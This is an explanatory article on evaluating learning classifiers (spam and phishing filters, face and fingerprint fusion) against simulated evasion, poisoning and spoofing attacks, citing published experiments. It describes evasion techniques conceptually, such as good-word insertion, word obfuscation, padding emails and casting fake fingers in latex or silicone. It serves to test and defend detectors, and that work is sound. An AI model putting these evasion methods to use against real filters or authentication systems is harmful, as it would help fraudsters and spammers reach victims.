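# Security evaluation of learning classifiers before deployment

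## What a security evaluation estimates and how it is built

Security evaluation measures how far a classifier's performance falls under simulated attacks while the classifier is still being designed. Designers use it for spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and biometric systems such as face or fingerprint recognition. All of these face opponents who gain when the classifier makes a mistake and will alter an email, a file or a fingerprint to cause one. The evaluation estimates how much damage such an opponent could do after release. This estimate is fairly easy to produce, but its reliability is harder to judge because the real opponent can study the classifier and adapt.

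### Classifiers, errors and the usual test

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. In security work there are usually two labels, legitimate and malicious. The input is a list of numbers, called features, computed from the email or file. A simple spam filter has one feature for each word in a vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The feature space is the set of all possible lists of these numbers, and the problem space is the set of real objects, such as emails, files and apps. The distinction matters because an attacker has to send a real object, and some lists of numbers do not correspond to any working object.

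Many spam filters are linear. A linear classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products, and labels the message as spam if the sum exceeds a threshold $T$. A learning algorithm sets the weights using training data, which are examples with known labels. The designer then runs the classifier on test data, which are labelled examples not used in training. For example, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained their spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and extracted almost 290,000 features from them.

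A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a legitimate input as malicious, and a false negative when it lets a malicious input through. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of malicious inputs caught against the share of legitimate inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot as a single number, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Since losing a legitimate email is usually worse than receiving another spam message, some evaluations count only the area where the false positive rate is below 10%, which makes the maximum score 0.1.

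Labelled data are scarce, so designers reuse them. In k-fold cross-validation, they split the collection into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part once. The average result is the estimate. Bootstrapping instead draws random samples with replacement. Either way, the training and test sets are random pieces of the same collection, so the estimate is good only if the inputs that arrive after release follow the same distribution as that collection, an assumption called stationarity.

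### Why cross-validation cannot measure security

An attacker deliberately breaks stationarity. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They used ten-fold cross-validation to test a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. Naive Bayes is a linear classifier that weighs each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in other mail. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate ones. Then a simulated spammer who knew the filter added up to 20 words to each spam message, starting with the words most typical of legitimate mail. The filter missed all 481 altered messages, while its false positives stayed at 2 because the legitimate mail had not changed.

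The figure of 94 was a good estimate of how the filter performs on spam whose senders are not reacting to it, so more data would not have helped predict its performance once they do.

Statisticians call ordinary change in data over time concept drift and have methods for handling it. Dalvi and colleagues argue that those methods allow the data to change with time but not as a function of the classifier. One of their side experiments shows why this matters. Twenty well-chosen words were enough to defeat their filter, but moving it to a different corpus had far less effect. They trained the filter on the linguistics corpus and tested it on one made up of conference announcements, job notices and other people's spam. After they dropped the class proportions, which differed between the corpora, the results were only marginally worse than those of a filter trained on the second corpus.

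### Waiting for attacks or simulating them

A designer can wait for attackers to adapt and then update the classifier. For example, a spammer studies the filter and writes "che4p" for "cheap". The designer collects the new messages and retrains the filter, which learns "che4p" as a spam word, and the spammer tries something else. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) call this the reactive arms race in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, and describe image spam as a case of it. In 2006 spammers began to put their text into attached images, where word-based filters could not find it. Filter designers added character recognition to extract the words, and signatures to block known spam images. Spammers defeated both by adding random noise to the images. Researchers then developed classifiers that used visual features of the images. Image spam later declined,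 but this may have been only because images take more time to make and more bandwidth to send. Biggio and colleagues do not settle the cause.

The alternative is for designers to anticipate and simulate the attacker's next move before release, measure the damage, repair what they can, and test the repaired design again. They cannot foresee every attack. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) claim only, and probably correctly, that this approach delays each step of the reactive race, because the attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find a weakness that the designer has not already found.

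An attacker and a designer can keep adapting to each other after the single move that an evaluation simulates. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that allowed for the spammer's best strategy, and it went back to missing only 93 of the 481 messages. But when they let spammer and filter take turns for many rounds, with the spammer adding words, the filter's average score never settled and alternated between two values. The added words became common in spam, so the filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later the filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again. An estimate of security therefore always applies to a particular attacker, and the designer has to state which one.

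### From a game to a taxonomy of attacks

Dalvi and colleagues modeled the spammer's choices in terms of costs and earnings. Each change to a message has a cost, each spam message that gets through earns something, and the spammer leaves a message alone if the least costly successful disguise would cost more than it would earn. The limit was twenty words because a delivered message was worth 20 units and each added word cost 1. This limit is an early form of the attack budget, the limit that an evaluation sets on its attacker, which can be measured in words changed, pixel change, share of the training data, queries or hours.

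Their spammer also knew everything about the filter, an assumption Lowd and Meek called unrealistic a year later. The attacker in Lowd and Meek's study sends messages to a test account behind the filter, sees which ones arrive, and uses the results to find a disguise that needs nearly as few changes as the best one. The 2004 spammer has what is now called white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the classifier. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of it. Lowd and Meek's attacker is close to black-box, but also assumes, reasonably, that the features are English words.

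*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted the possible attacks into a taxonomy. In 2010 the same group asked how to evaluate a learning system and decide whether it meets the requirements for secure learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) extended the taxonomy and discussed what limits an attacker's capabilities in particular applications. The taxonomy describes an attack by three properties.

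- Influence. A poisoning attack alters or adds training data so that the classifier learns a wrong rule; older papers say "causative". An evasion attack alters an input at test time so that the trained classifier mislabels it. Older papers use "exploratory" for this, and also for attacks that merely probe the trained classifier for information.
- Security violation. In an integrity violation malicious inputs pass as legitimate. In an availability violation the classifier makes so many errors, false alarms included, that legitimate users lose access to the service. In a privacy violation the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier.
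- Specificity. This runs on a scale from targeted, where the attacker cares about one or a few samples (this email must get through), to indiscriminate, where any sample will do.

The chapter on support vector machines by Biggio and colleagues illustrates the combinations with a detector of malicious PDF files. In an exploratory integrity attack, someone might submit PDFs to find out which attributes the detector looks for, then redesign a malicious file to avoid them. In a causative availability attack, someone might slip malware with the features of ordinary documents into the training set, so that the detector later blocks ordinary documents. In a privacy attack, someone could plant malicious PDFs that carry the marks of a particular author, then check whether the detector flags other files with the same marks, to learn something about who wrote the documents in the training set.

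### The attacker model

The 2014 framework extends the taxonomy with a way to turn a description of an attacker into a test set. Its attacker model consists of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, plus the assumption that the attacker is rational. Given these, the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem.

The attacker's goal combines a violation with a degree of specificity and is expressed as a quantity to maximise or minimise. In an indiscriminate integrity attack, the attacker may try to maximise the fraction of malicious samples that get through. In a targeted privacy attack, the attacker may try to minimise the number of queries needed to recover one enrolled user's fingerprint template.

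For knowledge, Biggio and colleagues go through the components of a classifier and ask of each whether the attacker knows it:

- (k.i) the examples from which the classifier learned;
- (k.ii) which features it reads;
- (k.iii) the algorithm that trained it and the general form of the resulting rule, for example that the rule is linear;
- (k.iv) the trained decision function with its parameters, for example the actual weights;
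- (k.v) feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it returns for queries.

The items overlap in practice. An attacker who already has the features and the weights gains nothing further from the training data or from queries. Such full knowledge is the usual worst case. It may be too pessimistic, according to the chapter on support vector machines, but it gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack. A more realistic attacker knows the learning algorithm and can send queries. This attacker can train a surrogate classifier that imitates the real one, work out the attack on the surrogate, and use it against the original. If evaluators assume the attacker knows even less, for example that the attacker doesn't know the features, the classifier will look safer, but that safety lasts only as long as the missing knowledge stays secret. Evaluators therefore often assume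 the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features.

Capability has four items:

- (c.i) whether the attacker can influence training data, test data or both;
- (c.ii) whether, and how far, the attack changes the class priors, that is the proportions of legitimate and malicious samples;
- (c.iii) how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones;
- (c.iv) which features the attacker can change and by how much.

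Most of the hard domain knowledge goes into (c.iv). Some features change together, so an attacker can't alter them separately. Any disguise must also leave malware working and a sales pitch persuasive.

The designer uses all this to derive the attack strategy, which specifies the new class proportions (a.i), the fraction of each class that the attack affects (a.ii), and exactly how it manipulates the features (a.iii).

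### From the attacker model to training and test sets

The next task is to build data sets that look as the data would look under attack. Write $X$ for the feature list and $Y$ for the class, which is $L$ (legitimate) or $M$ (malicious). Biggio and colleagues add a variable $A$, true ($T$) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false ($F$) otherwise. The features within a class then follow a mixture of two distributions:

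$$p(X|Y) = p(X|Y,A=T)\,p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y,A=F)\,p(A=F|Y)$$

The factor $p(A=T|Y)$ is the share of class $Y$ that the attacker controls. The framework keeps the stationarity assumption only for samples the attacker does not control ($A=F$), which still follow the distribution of the collected data. The distribution of samples with $A=T$ can seldom be written as a formula, so the designer generates fictitious attack samples, by any technique that suits the application, and uses their empirical distribution instead.

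The training data and the test data each have their own version of this model. To simulate evasion, the evaluator leaves the training distribution unchanged. In the test data, the evaluator sets $p(A=T|L)$ to 0, and sets $p(A=T|M)$ to 1 if the attacker disguises every malicious sample. To simulate poisoning, the evaluator changes the training distribution, often including its class proportions.

For example, suppose a detector misses 5% of untouched malware and 60% of disguised malware. If attackers disguise 30% of what they send, the detector misses 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%. If they disguise everything, it misses 60%. This nearly threefold difference comes entirely from (a.ii), which the designer has to assume.

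The sampling algorithm follows the model directly. To build a set of $n$ samples:

1. Draw a class $y$ from $p(Y)$.
2. Draw $a$, manipulated or not, from $p(A|Y=y)$.
3. Draw a feature list $x$ from $p(X|Y=y,A=a)$ if a formula for it exists. Otherwise pick one at random, with replacement, from the stock of samples of that class and kind.
4. Add the pair $(x,y)$ to the set, and go back to the start until the set holds $n$ pairs.

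If the simulation turns each collected malicious sample into exactly one disguised version, the stock can hold no more distinct attacks than there were collected malicious samples, however large $n$ is. In some poisoning attacks, each new attack sample depends on the current training set, including any poison already added. The designer then draws all the classes and flags first, fills in the untouched samples, and adds the attack samples one at a time.

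The framework has four steps. The designer first specifies the attack scenario (goal, knowledge, capability, strategy), then translates it into the distributions $p(Y)$, $p(A|Y)$ and $p(X|Y,A)$ for the training and test data. Next, the designer takes the pairs of training and test sets that cross-validation or bootstrapping would use and runs the algorithm on whichever sets the attack affects. The last step is to train, test and average as usual, so Biggio and colleagues expect the statistical error of the result to resemble that of ordinary cross-validation. This is reasonable, but that error reflects only sampling variation and leaves out uncertainty about whether the designer imagined the right attacker.

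One run measures performance at one attack strength. Repeating it with increasing attack budgets gives the security evaluation curve, which plots performance against attack budget. At a budget of zero there are no attack samples, so the curve starts at the value that classical testing would have reported. The designer looks for performance that falls slowly as the budget grows. Two classifiers can perform equally well without an attack but differently under a small one, and cross-validation can't detect that difference.

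### Worst-case error, and how an estimate of it goes wrong

For evasion attacks, the quantity behind such a curve is the worst-case error: the expected value, over inputs, of the largest error that any allowed change can cause. Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $B(x)$ be the set of everything the attacker can turn the input $x$ into within the budget, $x$ itself included. Then

$$R(B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\,[f(x') \neq y]\Big]$$

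The bracketed indicator equals 1 when the classifier gets $x'$ wrong and 0 otherwise. An input therefore counts as an error if at least one allowed change makes the classifier wrong, and $R(B)$ is the share of such inputs. Robust accuracy is $1-R(B)$. The maximum is inside the expectation because the attacker may tailor the change to each input. Applying a single change to all inputs can never cause more errors and usually causes fewer. In poisoning, the maximum is outside the expectation because the attacker commits to one corrupted training set, which affects all later inputs.

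Under this definition, worst-case error can never fall as the budget grows, because a bigger budget only adds options to $B(x)$. If a measured evasion curve shows performance recovering under a clearly stronger attack by more than sampling noise can explain, the attack simulation is flawed.

Computing the maximum is the trouble. For a linear spam filter and a limit on the number of words changed it is easy: change the words with the largest weights first. For most other classifiers nobody can check every option. Choosing 20 words to add from a list of 23,000 already allows more than $10^{68}$ combinations. So the designer searches, finds the best attack the search can find, and measures the error under that. Call the result $\hat{R}$, and let $R^*$ be the error that real attackers will cause after release. The gap between them splits into two parts:

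$$\hat{R} - R^* = \big[\hat{R} - R(B)\big] + \big[R(B) - R^*\big]$$

The bracket $\hat{R} - R(B)$ measures the quality of the search. Apart from sampling noise, it is never positive, because no attack the search finds can do more damage than the most damaging attack within the assumed limits. A weak search therefore understates the worst case.

Lowd and Meek's experiments show how large the shortfall can be even against simple linear filters. More than half the time, their query-based search found a disguise that changed at most 17% more words than necessary, but in the worst case it changed 50% more. Suppose the smallest disguise for some message takes 8 words, the search finds one with 12, and the budget is 10. The designer would record the message as safely blocked, even though an attacker could disguise it within the budget. In 16.3% of the runs against a naive Bayes filter, and 27.6%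 of those against a maximum entropy filter (another linear type), the search could not start because it never found a word whose presence tipped the decision. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would stop a real attacker, since adjusting the subject line or starting from another pair of emails would probably have been enough.

The search is weakest when it ignores the classifier's defences. Evaluators try to address this with adaptive attacks, which they design for the particular classifier and its defences, and with red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system on the designer's behalf. Mathematical proof does not depend on search. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the answer, so it cannot exceed robust accuracy.

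No proof helps with the other bracket, $R(B) - R^*$, which can have either sign. It is positive, making the estimate too pessimistic, when the assumed limits are wider than a real attacker's. The standard example is assuming that the attacker knows all the weights. Another is assuming that a forger can copy a fingerprint perfectly, which Biggio and colleagues do in their biometric tests and describe as possibly too pessimistic. Real attackers also often fail to make the best use of what they have, as Dalvi and colleagues remark.

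If an evaluation assumes tighter limits on the attacker than the real ones, it overestimates how well the classifier will perform under attack. The spam experiments of 2004 tested the same filter on the same 481 messages against spammers with different powers. A spammer who could only replace words with dictionary synonyms, 20 at most, got 408 messages through. One who could add 200 characters' worth of new words got 477 through, and one who could add any 20 words got all of them through. A designer who had considered only synonyms would have expected to keep catching about 15% of the spam. Lowd and Meek's results vary with the attacker's vocabulary in a similar way. Against naive Bayes, an attacker choosing from 23,000 English words needed a median of 23 changes, and one restricted to the 1,000 most common words needed 34. However, the smaller list took about a tenth as many queries (25,000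 against 261,000), so it is not obvious which list a real spammer would prefer.

The two errors can also cancel, so a weak search within overly generous limits may give an estimate close to the truth, but nobody could tell this from the number alone. If the simulation finds a damaging attack that a real attacker could clearly carry out, the weakness is real, however crude the search. If it finds none, the classifier may be strong, the search may be poor, or the real attacker may be able to do something not included in $B(x)$.

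Biggio and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their framework. First, the evaluation is empirical, so its results depend on the data the designer happened to collect. An analytical evaluation would avoid this, but it needs a complete mathematical model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to write down for real applications. Second, the framework is general enough to include any technique for simulating attacks, so it offers only high-level guidance on how to simulate one. Someone who knows the application has to supply the realistic constraints on a spammer, a fingerprint forger or a network intruder.

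## A spam filter chosen under word manipulation

Biggio and colleagues first apply their framework to a designer's choice among eight spam filters that perform about equally well in a standard test. The designer simulates an attack to see whether the filters are equally hard to evade.

All eight are linear filters with one binary feature per word, like several real filters, including SpamAssassin and SpamBayes. Four are support vector machines (SVMs), whose weights are trained to separate spam from legitimate mail by the widest margin. The other four use logistic regression, which fits the weights so that the weighted sum estimates the log odds that a message is spam. Each type has four versions, with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Biggio and colleagues chose the words by information gain, which measures how much the presence of a word reveals about the class of the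 message.

The emails come from TREC 2007, a public corpus of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages. Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 in chronological order, trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the next 10,000. The test mail is therefore newer than the training mail, as it would be after deployment.

The simulated spammer wants to get as much spam as possible through the filter, and knows its vocabulary, weights and threshold. The spammer cannot alter the training data or legitimate mail, but can change up to $n$ words in each spam message in two ways. Good-word insertion adds a word typical of legitimate mail, which switches that word's feature from 0 to 1. Bad-word obfuscation misspells a word typical of spam so that the filter no longer recognises it, which switches that word's feature from 1 to 0.

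### The optimal attack on a linear filter

The filter computes a score $g(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + w_0$, where $w_0$ is a constant called the bias, and labels the message as spam if the score is 0 or more. The spammer looks for the altered message $x'$ with the lowest score:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i w_i x'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le n$$

The constraint counts the flipped features. Because the score is a plain sum, flipping feature $i$ moves it by exactly $|w_i|$, whatever other changes the spammer makes. A flip lowers the score only when the spammer inserts a word with a negative weight or obfuscates one with a positive weight. So the best attack is to sort these flips by $|w_i|$, largest first, and make the first $n$. The message evades the filter once the absolute values of the flipped weights add up to more than its original score.

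For example, take a filter with a bias of 0 and a message that contains two bad words and neither of two good words. Suppose the bad words have weights +4 and +1 and the good words have −4 and −1. The message scores 5. A second filter gives both bad words +2.5 and both good words −2.5, so the message again scores 5. The optimal attack lowers the two scores at different speeds:

| Words changed | Score with weights +4, +1, −4, −1 | Score with weights +2.5, +2.5, −2.5, −2.5 |
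|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −3 (evades) | 0 (still spam) |
| 3 | −4 | −2.5 (evades) |
| 4 | −5 | −5 |

An ordinary test on this message could not tell the two filters apart, but the second one costs the spammer an extra word.

The sorting rule finds the spammer's best attack exactly, so a weak search cannot make these filters look safer than they are. Any error in the estimate comes from the data or the assumptions about the spammer.

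### Equal without an attack, unequal under one

Biggio and colleagues measure performance by the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates from 0 to 10%:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{10\%} = \int_0^{0.1} \mathrm{TP}(\mathrm{FP})\, d\mathrm{FP}$$

Here TP is the share of spam caught and FP is the share of legitimate mail wrongly flagged. The maximum score is 0.1. A filter that catches 90% of spam at every threshold in this range scores 0.09, and random guessing scores 0.005. Because the measure covers many thresholds, the simulated spammer uses all $n$ changes on every message instead of stopping when the message gets past one threshold.

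With $n = 0$, all eight filters perform very similarly, and a designer who relied on the ordinary test could pick any of them. As $n$ grows, their scores fall at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly does best at every attack strength. But all eight scores reach zero between 30 and 50 changed words, where the filters catch no spam even at a threshold that blocks 10% of legitimate mail.

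So Biggio and colleagues recommend logistic regression with 20,000 words, which loses no accuracy when there is no attack and is harder to evade. The recommendation is sound for this attack, although it comes from one split of one corpus. The choice also matters only against spammers who change fewer than about 50 words.

### Spreading the weight evenly

The worked example suggests why filters of equal accuracy can differ so much. Suppose the spammer can make $m$ useful flips in a message, and their absolute weights add up to $W$. The $n$ largest weights add up to at least $nW/m$, with equality only if all the weights are equal. So for a given total, the spammer has to change the most words when the weights are even. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, had already proposed making linear filters more robust by keeping the weights as even as possible,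 an idea that later reappears in malware detection.

Logistic regression with 20,000 words may have done best because its weights were more even, since a large vocabulary lets a filter spread the evidence over more words. Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, because the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse. Biggio and colleagues do not report how the weights of the eight filters were distributed, so even weights are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for this result.

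An earlier study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), gives more direct evidence. It compared a naive Bayes filter with a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter, rescaling the weights of both so that added words with a total weight of −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. The average negative weight was almost the same in the two filters, −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy, but the most negative weight was −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for maximum entropy. A single word could therefore supply more than 60% of the weight needed to get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. Using the best word lists they could find by querying the filters, Lowd and Meek needed 29 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 9 to do the same with maximum entropy.

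Lowd and Meek then retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped further, but they expected it to reduce accuracy on unaltered mail. Making the weights more even can therefore reduce accuracy more than the TREC experiment suggests.

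Globerson and Roweis (2006) object that such penalties take no account of the task. They instead train a classifier to do as well as possible when an opponent deletes the features whose loss does the most damage. This design is tailored more closely to a particular attack, so it depends more on guessing that attack correctly.

### A spammer with less knowledge

Biggio and colleagues rank their filters on the assumption that the spammer knows every weight. Lowd and Meek's results show that a ranking can reverse when the spammer knows less. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through and the average number of test messages the spammer has to send first.

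| How the spammer finds good words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public text, with no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| By testing words until enough good ones turn up | 59 words (3,083 messages) | 20 words (4,262 messages) |
| By testing for the best words | 29 words (61,982 messages) | 9 words (68,987 messages) |

A spammer without access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words backfire, because so much spam already contains them. Words that are far more frequent in news articles or online discussions than in spam work better, but the spammer can't easily tell which source to use. Reuters news was the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, where it required 735 words. The maximum entropy filter's large weights are a serious weakness only if a spammer can find the words that carry them.

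A designer who tested only against spammers with full knowledge of the filter would choose naive Bayes here. That choice is probably wrong if most spammers cannot query the filter, especially since the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam when nobody was attacking. The TREC experiment does not compare spammers with different levels of knowledge, so logistic regression with 20,000 words might not keep its lead against a less informed spammer.

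The simulation also changes lists of features rather than actual emails. For word features this is a fairly minor simplification, since anyone can add a word to a message. Obfuscating a word is less certain to work. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, correct misspellings and split run-together words before classification, which can restore a feature the spammer had removed. The budget of $n$ words also doesn't measure whether the message still works as an advertisement. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer can hide a list of good words in plausible text, for instance by copying paragraphs from the internet that contain many of them.

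The designer can also respond to an attack by retraining the filter. Lowd and Meek attacked with lists of 1,000 good words, adding up to 100 of them to each message. With the best lists, the attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining on data that included altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. This defense depends on the designer retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they hope is possible. There is reason for caution, because when the spammer and filter alternated in the work of Dalvi and colleagues, each side kept undoing the other's last move.

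### Tests on recent phishing filters

Since the TREC experiment, many filters have adopted neural networks that take word order and context into account, but researchers still test the older design alongside them. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, compared logistic regression on 20,000 words and word pairs with DistilBERT, a small neural language model. They trained both using 82,255 emails from six public collections. Logistic regression classified 98.6% of ordinary test emails correctly, and DistilBERT 99.0%. On 275 emails that other researchers had altered with automatic word- and character-level attacks, the figures were 64.0% and 63.6%, a difference of one email.

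Most of that loss came from legitimate emails flagged as phishing, not from evasion. Logistic regression missed 21 of the 163 phishing emails, or 13%, compared with about 1% in the ordinary test. It flagged 78 of the 112 legitimate emails, and DistilBERT flagged 85. A filter that called everything phishing would have been 59% accurate on this set. A phisher has no reason to alter other people's legitimate mail, and the TREC simulation leaves it untouched. Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not test the unaltered originals, so some of the loss may come from moving to an unfamiliar collection of mail. The drop of about 35 points therefore exaggerates the threat. But the test is also too lenient in one respect, because the altered emails date from 2023 and nobody had adapted them to these two classifiers.

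Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhishSigma++*, tested a cruder version of the good-word attack. They padded malicious emails with text from legitimate ones, without consulting the filter, and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious mail caught with the share of flagged mail that really is malicious, and is at most 1. SpamBayes fell from 0.97 to 0.33 when padding made up 40% of the body. At 80% padding, which makes the body five times its original length, it scored 0.02 and caught only about 1% of the malicious mail. A released DistilBERT phishing detector fell from 0.94 to 0.73. A spammer evidently does not need to know a word-based filter's weights to defeat it, provided there is room for enough text.

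Shang and colleagues' own detector, PhishSigma++, stayed at 0.96. It relies largely on relations between parts of an email, such as whether the sender's domain matches the links, and padding the body does not change the headers or links. The comparison slightly favours PhishSigma++, because they refitted it on the padded corpus but did not retrain SpamBayes or DistilBERT. But refitting alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since a refitted naive Bayes text filter still fell to 0.50. More important, the simulated attacker never targets the features PhishSigma++ depends on. Shang and colleagues leave disguised links and forged headers to future work, so the 0.96 figure applies only to attackers who pad the text.

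Attackers can now also have a language model rewrite the whole message. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a study in which such rewriting substantially lowered detection by Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint, and by SVM and logistic regression classifiers. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of phishing written by language models, covers methods that automatically search for rewrites that evade detection. A limit of 50 changed words would exclude many of these rewrites, even when they keep the same link and request to the victim.

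## A face and fingerprint system tested with fake traits

A spammer who adds a word to an email knows exactly which feature will change, but an impostor can't be sure what score a latex finger will get, because that depends on the mould, the material and the scanner. Designers of biometric systems have the same difficulty, because making and testing fakes is slow, and simulating them means guessing how well they would score. In their second example, Biggio and colleagues assume that every fake is perfect. The same group's other experiments, with fabricated faces and fingers, can be used to check that assumption.

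### From two scores to one decision

The system stores a reference template of each authorised user's face and fingerprint. A person claims to be one of these users and presents a face and a finger. A face matcher compares the face with the stored template and returns a score, which is higher the more alike they are, and a fingerprint matcher does the same for the finger. A fusion rule then turns the two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, into a decision. The rule in this example uses a likelihood ratio, and accepts the person if

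$$\frac{p(s_1|G)}{p(s_1|I)} \times \frac{p(s_2|G)}{p(s_2|I)} \ge t$$

where $G$ stands for genuine users and $I$ for impostors. Each fraction compares how common a score is among genuine users with how common it is among impostors. Multiplying the fractions assumes that the two scores are independent within each group, which is a usual assumption in biometrics. The threshold $t$ sets the balance between the genuine acceptance rate, the share of genuine attempts that the system accepts, and the false acceptance rate, the share of impostor attempts that it accepts.

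Under the formula, an impostor may be able to fool such a system by faking only one trait. Designers commonly believed that the impostor would have to fake both, which would make the system safer against fakes than a single matcher. Suppose the threshold is 100, and an impostor's own face and finger give fractions of 1/20 and 1/1,000, whose product is far too low. A good fake finger might raise the second fraction to 10,000. The product would then be 500, and the system would accept the impostor despite the wrong face. The second fraction can get that large because the designer estimates $p(s_2|I)$ from impostors who used their own fingers and hardly ever scored well.

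### The simulation with perfect fakes

The simulated impostor wants the system to accept them as a particular user. They know who that user is and which traits the system reads, but know nothing about the fusion rule and get no feedback from it. They can fake one trait, and Biggio and colleagues ran the evaluation once with a fake face and once with a fake fingerprint.

Biggio and colleagues used the Biometric Score Set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains ready-made matching scores for 517 users, so they needed no actual faces or fingers. For each matcher, a user has one genuine score and 516 impostor scores. They estimated the score distributions on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. To simulate a fake fingerprint, they replaced the impostor's fingerprint score with that of a genuine user and left the face score unchanged. They assumed a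 perfect fake, one that scores exactly as the live finger would.

At the chosen threshold, the system accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. The false acceptance rate rose to about 10% with a faked face and about 70% with a faked fingerprint. An impostor who faked both traits perfectly would be accepted as often as a genuine user, 90% of the time, so faking the fingerprint alone achieves most of what faking both would. These percentages are rough because the fakes are drawn from only about 100 genuine scores, one fifth of the 517 users. But sampling error can't explain a rise from 0.1% to 70%, so if perfect fakes are possible, the belief that an impostor must fake both traits is wrong for this system.

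### What fabricated faces and fingers scored

The group had already tested how realistic the assumption of perfect fakes is. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (2012), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues attacked face and fingerprint systems with actual fake traits. They confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to fool a system, and found that assuming perfect fakes can overstate the danger.

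Akhtar's doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012), gives detailed figures for experiments of this kind. He used fake fingers cast in silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate from moulds into which the users had pressed their fingers. To fake faces, he held up a laptop displaying a photo of the user. Some photos came from the same sessions as the system's test images. Others were personal photos that users supplied, similar to what an attacker might find on the web. No public data set had fakes of both traits for the same people, so Akhtar paired faces and fingers from different people at random and averaged the results over 25 runs.

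The table shows the share of impostors that the likelihood ratio rule accepts at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of impostors who use no fake traits.

| Faked trait | Real fake | Fake assumed perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Finger, latex | 56% | 92% |
| Finger, silicone | 10% | 94% |
| Face, photo from the test sessions | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Face, personal photo | 0.08% | 0.13% |

The simulation overstated the risk from fake fingerprints, by a factor of nine for silicone. A cast leaves flaws in the image and loses some of the minutiae, the ridge endings and forks that the matcher compares. Even so, the silicone fingers raised false acceptance about a hundredfold. Faking the face as well raised the latex attack's success rate only from 56% to 57%. The tests therefore support the simulation's main conclusion that one good fake defeats the fused system far too often.

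Photos from the test sessions scored almost as well as live faces, so the perfect-fake assumption was about right for faces. But even a perfect fake face let in hardly any impostors, compared with about 10% in the NIST simulation. Akhtar's face matcher was much less accurate than his fingerprint matcher, so the likelihood ratio rule gave the face score little influence. Simply adding the two scores gives the face more influence, and under that rule the same photos let in 8.8% of impostors, though the rule also rejected 23% of genuine users. How much one faked trait achieves depends on the matchers and the fusion rule as well as on the fake, so the NIST percentages don't carry over to other systems.

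The users also cooperated in making the moulds for the real fakes, an advantage many attackers lack. On the other hand, the table counts single attempts, and an attacker who can try several times would do better.

Assuming that fakes are perfect can also lead to a worse design. Akhtar tested a fusion rule that other researchers had built to resist perfect fakes. Against silicone fingers, it accepted 9.6% of impostors, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary likelihood ratio, but on average it rejected 8.3% of genuine users instead of 4.6%.

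### Simulating imperfect fakes

A designer who doesn't want to make fakes can still simulate imperfect ones. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, generate the score of a fake by mixing a genuine score with an impostor score:

$$S^F = \alpha S^G + (1-\alpha) S^I$$

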